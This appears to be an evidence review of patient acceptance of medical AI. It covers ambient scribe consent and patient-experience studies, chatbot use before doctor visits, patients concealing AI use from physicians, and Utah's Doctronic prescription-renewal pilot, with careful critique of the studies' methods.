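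### How many patients refuse an ambient scribe

Refusing an AI scribe is the clearest sign that a patient does not accept it, but researchers have not always counted refusals. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which 79 clinicians had to ask patients for verbal consent, but the researchers did not record how many refused. UCLA Health (2025) tracked refusals in its randomised trial of two scribes, though the main outcomes were physicians' writing time and burnout.

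*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians in that trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits. Patients did not necessarily refuse in the rest, since a physician may leave a scribe off out of habit or because the patient speaks a language it cannot handle. Some clinicians also choose whom to ask. At NYU Langone Health in New York, clinicians described a "gut feeling" for which patients would not like the tool. If they don't ask those patients, few patients will refuse, even if many would have liked to.

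A Stanford survey provides better figures on reluctance. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 2,202 patients surveyed after visits in which a clinician had used a scribe. Clinicians had to tell patients about the recording, and patients could decline it. For a future visit with the same clinician, 73.6% wanted the scribe again, 18.9% did not, and the rest gave no answer. About one in five of those who answered had therefore accepted a recording they did not want repeated. Some may have changed their minds during the visit, but others probably found it awkward to refuse a doctor who was about to examine them.

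The survey left out everyone who had declined the scribe, so it overstates how keen patients are. Shah and colleagues did not know the response rate, and about 60% of respondents were 70 or older. They also did not ask patients about trust.

Consent also depends on what the clinician explains. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 patients at NYU Langone who had already experienced an AI scribe. After a brief explanation, 81.6% consented, but only 55.3% did when the explanation also covered the AI's features, data storage and a company's involvement. These seem to be answers to sample wordings in an online survey, and people may refuse more easily on a screen than in front of a doctor. The patients were also mostly graduates, with an average age of 37.

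Even so, the drop is good evidence that adoption is easier when patients know little, though it does not show that they distrust their doctors. About 75% were comfortable with their physician using the tool, but 59% did not want the company that made it to have their data. One patient assumed that a good hospital would have tested the technology rigorously, while another "would never see a doctor who uses this". A doctor's approval may reassure patients about the note but not about the company.

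Patients can also accept a scribe and then withhold information. In the same survey, 35% said that with a scribe running they were likely to censor what they said about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A clinic that counted only refusals would miss this, and a doctor who doesn't hear about a patient's drug use could prescribe something dangerous.

### Whether scribes improve the visit

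If scribes free doctors from typing, as Topol hopes, patients should notice more attention and perhaps trust their doctors more. So far the randomised trials have produced much more evidence about doctors than about patients. At UCLA, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes for two months. One scribe cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other had no significant effect. In a second, multistate randomised trial, clinicians with scribes had less work exhaustion and spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

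The UCLA team also plans to compare patients' ratings of whether the physician explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time (UCLA Health, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, 2026). The registry entry, dated January 2026, contains no results. Any effect will be hard to detect, because the analysis counts all the visits of physicians who had a scribe, whether or not they switched it on. If a scribe raised ratings by three points in the visits that used it, the group's average would rise by only about one point.

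A randomised pilot of human scribes in the American health system for veterans gives some idea of what to expect from AI scribes, since both take over the doctor's typing. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* reports 12 comparisons of patient satisfaction in cardiology and orthopaedics. Only one showed a significant difference, a rise of 0.07 points in cardiology patients' trust in the clinic. If the tests were independent and scribes had no real effect, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹²). Ratings of how carefully the cardiologists listened did not change detectably.

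Non-randomised studies have found somewhat more favourable results for AI scribes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared visits with and without a scribe at 14 emergency departments. Harvey and colleagues compared patients' ratings before and during the Hawaiian pilot. *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* (Davis, 2026) made the same comparison for 49 clinicians in Rochester, New York.

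| Study | Comparison | Patients' rating | Without scribe | With scribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Different visits, same period | Top score for taking time to listen | 76.6% | 82.0% |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Different visits, same period | Top score for likelihood to recommend | 75.0% | 77.6% |
| Harvey and colleagues | Before and during, frequent users | Clinician definitely listened carefully | 92.6% | 93.2% |
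| Davis | Before and after | Concern for questions or worries, out of 100 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Davis | Before and after | Likelihood to recommend, out of 100 | 94.0 | 94.9 |

Only the emergency departments' listening score and Rochester's score for concern rose significantly. Clinicians in the emergency departments decided when to use the scribe, and used it for 8.6% of notes. They may have chosen calmer visits, in which they would have listened well anyway. Patients seen with the scribe were slightly less likely to have arrived by ambulance or to need immediate treatment.

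The Rochester study had no control group, so anything else that changed at the clinics could explain the rise. Scores for concern also rose more among clinicians who used the scribe in less than half of their visits (3.2 points) than among heavier users (1.8 points), though one would normally expect the opposite if the scribe caused the improvement. Davis suggests that occasional users may have saved the scribe for visits that needed more conversation.

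In Hawaii, clinicians' average rating of their own ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5, while their patients' ratings hardly changed. Perhaps the clinicians had already hidden their distraction well. Their patients' ratings also had little room to improve, because nearly 93% of frequent users' patients had already given the best answer.

The evidence that doctors look at patients more when they use an AI scribe comes largely from people's impressions. One physician at NYU Langone described stepping back from the monitor and looking at patients directly. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their physician had focused on them more. The patients had no same-day visit without a scribe for comparison, and the wording of the question suggested an improvement.

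These studies give no sign that scribes make visits worse for the average patient, and scribes may make visits slightly better. The studies do not show how scribes affect patients' trust in the doctor, because listening scores measure only part of that trust.

### How much doctors correct

Patients who accept a scribe often count on the doctor to correct the note. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so correction is necessary. In Hawaii, clinicians assessed 494 AI-drafted notes and left 21% unedited. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that clinicians at an Australian hospital service accepted 58% of the scribe's drafts without changes, and that some content was incorrect or invented.

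An unedited note may be accurate, or the doctor may not have read it properly, and the patient usually cannot tell which.

### People who ask a chatbot first

Chatbots are a harder test of the trust argument because no doctor vouches for their answers. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 51% of American adults used AI chatbots. Half of these users asked chatbots what was causing their symptoms, 44% asked about treatments, and 29% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. The last group is about 15% of all adults (0.51 × 0.29).

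Many people may use chatbots because doctors are hard to reach rather than because they trust software. Among chatbot users, 55% used them to get quick health information and 43% to get information at little or no cost. These people might prefer a doctor who was free and available at any hour. But 35% used chatbots for health matters they were uncomfortable talking about, and they may have liked that no person was involved. Patients sometimes want nobody there, which is a problem for the argument that they need someone with goodwill towards them.

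People also use chatbots without trusting them completely. Of those who used them for health, 46% found the information extremely or very helpful, but only 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with them. Asking a general question about chest pain takes less trust than uploading medical records.

Some people then act without professional advice, as about half of the adults in Ohio State's poll had done. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026), a Polish survey of 1,044 adults conducted in March and April 2026, gives more detail on what such decisions involve. The researchers recruited people mainly through Instagram, starting with an account about AI, which helps explain why 84% had used AI for health. That figure does not describe Poles in general, but the survey can still show what people who use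 AI do next.

Of the 880 who had used AI for health, 43% had changed their health behaviour because of it without first consulting a physician. Most of the changes were fairly minor, such as a new diet, a supplement or an over-the-counter medicine. But 56 people, about 6% of the AI users, had stopped taking a medicine. The survey did not establish whether these medicines were prescribed.

Among the 519 respondents who had used AI before a medical visit, 52% had booked a visit sooner as a result, while 28% had at some time decided against one because the AI suggested they did not need it. The survey cannot show how many of the skipped visits were necessary. Skipping a visit saves everybody time if the patient only has a cold, but a patient with a heart problem may die.

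### Patients who don't tell their doctors

Wójcik and colleagues asked the same 519 people whether they had told their physician about using AI, and 82.5% said no and 11.9% said yes. Some may not have seen a physician afterwards, so the 82.5% may include people who had no chance to mention it. However, the share was almost the same (82.7%) among those who had never given up a visit because of AI.

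Among those who answered no, 88% feared a negative reaction and 73% did not want to undermine the physician's authority. These people were protecting their relationship with the doctor, which suggests it still mattered to them.

A survey by Zocdoc, a doctor-booking company, found much less secrecy, with about a fifth of patients trying to hide their AI use, according to TechTarget's *Patients hide their AI use, but docs say they don't have to*. Part of the difference is that a patient can fail to mention a chatbot without trying to hide it. Patients who trusted their providers were less likely to hide their AI use and more likely to book an appointment after consulting AI. This fits the idea that patients who trust their doctor use chatbots alongside that doctor, but it is a correlation, and Zocdoc has a commercial interest in people booking appointments.

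Patients may overestimate how badly doctors will react to their use of AI. In the Zocdoc survey, 77% of doctors felt positively about patients using AI for medical concerns, and 78% wanted to be told when patients used it. But 83% said they had to correct information that patients had got from AI.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, found similar secrecy in interviews with 48 Chinese adults who had used AI for health. Many presented the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts. Those who did mention AI generally reported that the doctor responded well and explained more, although they may have picked doctors who seemed receptive. Physicians may hide their AI use too, so a doctor and a patient could both consult a chatbot about the same problem without telling each other.

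### Whether using AI makes patients trust doctors more

*Patients using AI trust their doctors more* (Yesil, October 2026) presents Ding and Wang's research as evidence for its title, but the research does not support that claim. Besides the interviews, Ding and Wang surveyed 546 people in China who had all used AI to interpret symptoms and seen a health professional in the previous six months. Because the survey had no comparison group of people who did not use AI, it cannot show whether users trust doctors more than non-users do.

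Ding and Wang found that, among AI users, those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also trusted physicians more (a correlation of 0.49). They proposed two reasons. Patients may trust a doctor more when the AI agrees with the diagnosis, and AI may help them understand the doctor's reasoning. Each additional point in a user's rating of the AI was associated with about 0.48 points more trust in physicians. Agreement accounted for 0.10 of this and understanding for 0.13, while neither accounted for the remaining 0.25.

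A simpler explanation is that some people give favourable answers about everything. The survey's six main measures all correlated with one another, at between 0.44 and 0.63. Respondents answered every question in a single online survey, and the analysis did not adjust for age, education or health. The AI consultation and the medical visit could concern different illnesses. Ding and Wang describe their results as associations, whereas Yesil writes that agreement and understanding "directly increased" trust.

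The interviews are more convincing about how AI might affect trust. One participant with stomach pain feared a virus, but the AI and the physician both suspected something the participant had eaten. Their agreement made the participant trust the physician more. Another participant had a radiating pain that the AI suggested could be shingles. The first physician ordered a breast examination because there was no rash, but a second physician confirmed that shingles could cause such pain. The participant then trusted the first physician less. If these cases are typical, chatbots may raise trust in doctors who are right and lower it in doctors who are wrong. But a chatbot that is confidently wrong could also make a patient distrust a good doctor.

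Testing the headline claim would require a trial that offers a chatbot to a random half of patients before their appointments and measures their trust in the doctor afterwards. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) partly meets this requirement. It surveyed participants about their experience of the visit 14 days after they had used AI to prepare for it, but only as an exploratory outcome. Clinicians rated AI conversations from each group, so the study apparently compared AI tools with one another rather than with no AI.

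### Prescriptions renewed by AI

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot to test whether an AI system made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

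The AI does not yet work alone. According to Healthesystems, in the first of three phases a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. Pharmacists can see that AI produced a renewal and can refer it to a physician. The programme was still in this phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on its first five months, so uptake had probably been small. Low uptake need not reflect distrust, because few patients may have heard of the service.

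In those five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. They disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), or roughly one in 15. The physicians worked for Doctronic. Their disagreement does not necessarily mean the renewal would have caused harm, but patients in that group still have reason to want a doctor to review their renewal.

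The visible resistance has come from the medical profession rather than from patients. *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the state's licensing board to push for strong safeguards and physician oversight. If the pilot stalls, it may be because doctors distrust AI or want to protect their own role, regardless of what patients think.

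Even high uptake in Utah would be only modest evidence that patients accept AI without a doctor. A patient who renews a blood pressure prescription is continuing a treatment that a clinician chose, which takes less trust than letting AI choose the first treatment.

### Which cases separate the two readings

Scribes help distinguish the effect of patients knowing about AI from the effect of a doctor supervising it, because patients know about the recording and a doctor stays in charge. Most patients at Stanford wanted the scribe again, so adoption does not depend on patients being unaware of it. But the drop in consent at NYU Langone suggests that adoption is easier when patients know few details, especially about the company.

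Many people also accept health information from chatbots with no doctor involved, and some act on it. This contradicts the strongest form of the trust argument, that patients accept AI only as far as a doctor they trust vouches for it. Most still seem to want a doctor for the larger decisions. In the Zocdoc survey, 83% thought a diagnosis should come from a doctor rather than AI, and only 7% would take a health question to AI alone.

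Responses from older people may also suggest that supervision matters. In the Polish survey, AI users aged 65 and over rated their trust in AI at 1.76 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for those aged 25 to 34. Yet most of Stanford's respondents were 70 or older, and most of them wanted their clinician to use the scribe again. Older people may distrust a chatbot but accept AI that their own doctor uses, though this comparison is only suggestive because the countries, tools and samples all differ.

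The second reading therefore fits the tools inside hospitals better, while the first fits the use of chatbots for information. Neither has had a fair test on serious treatment decisions, because patients have rarely had to choose between AI and an equally available doctor. Utah could run a fair test by offering people who need a prescription renewal either the AI or their own doctor, on the same day and at the same price, and telling them plainly who would check the result. If many chose the AI, the state could cautiously repeat the offer for new prescriptions.
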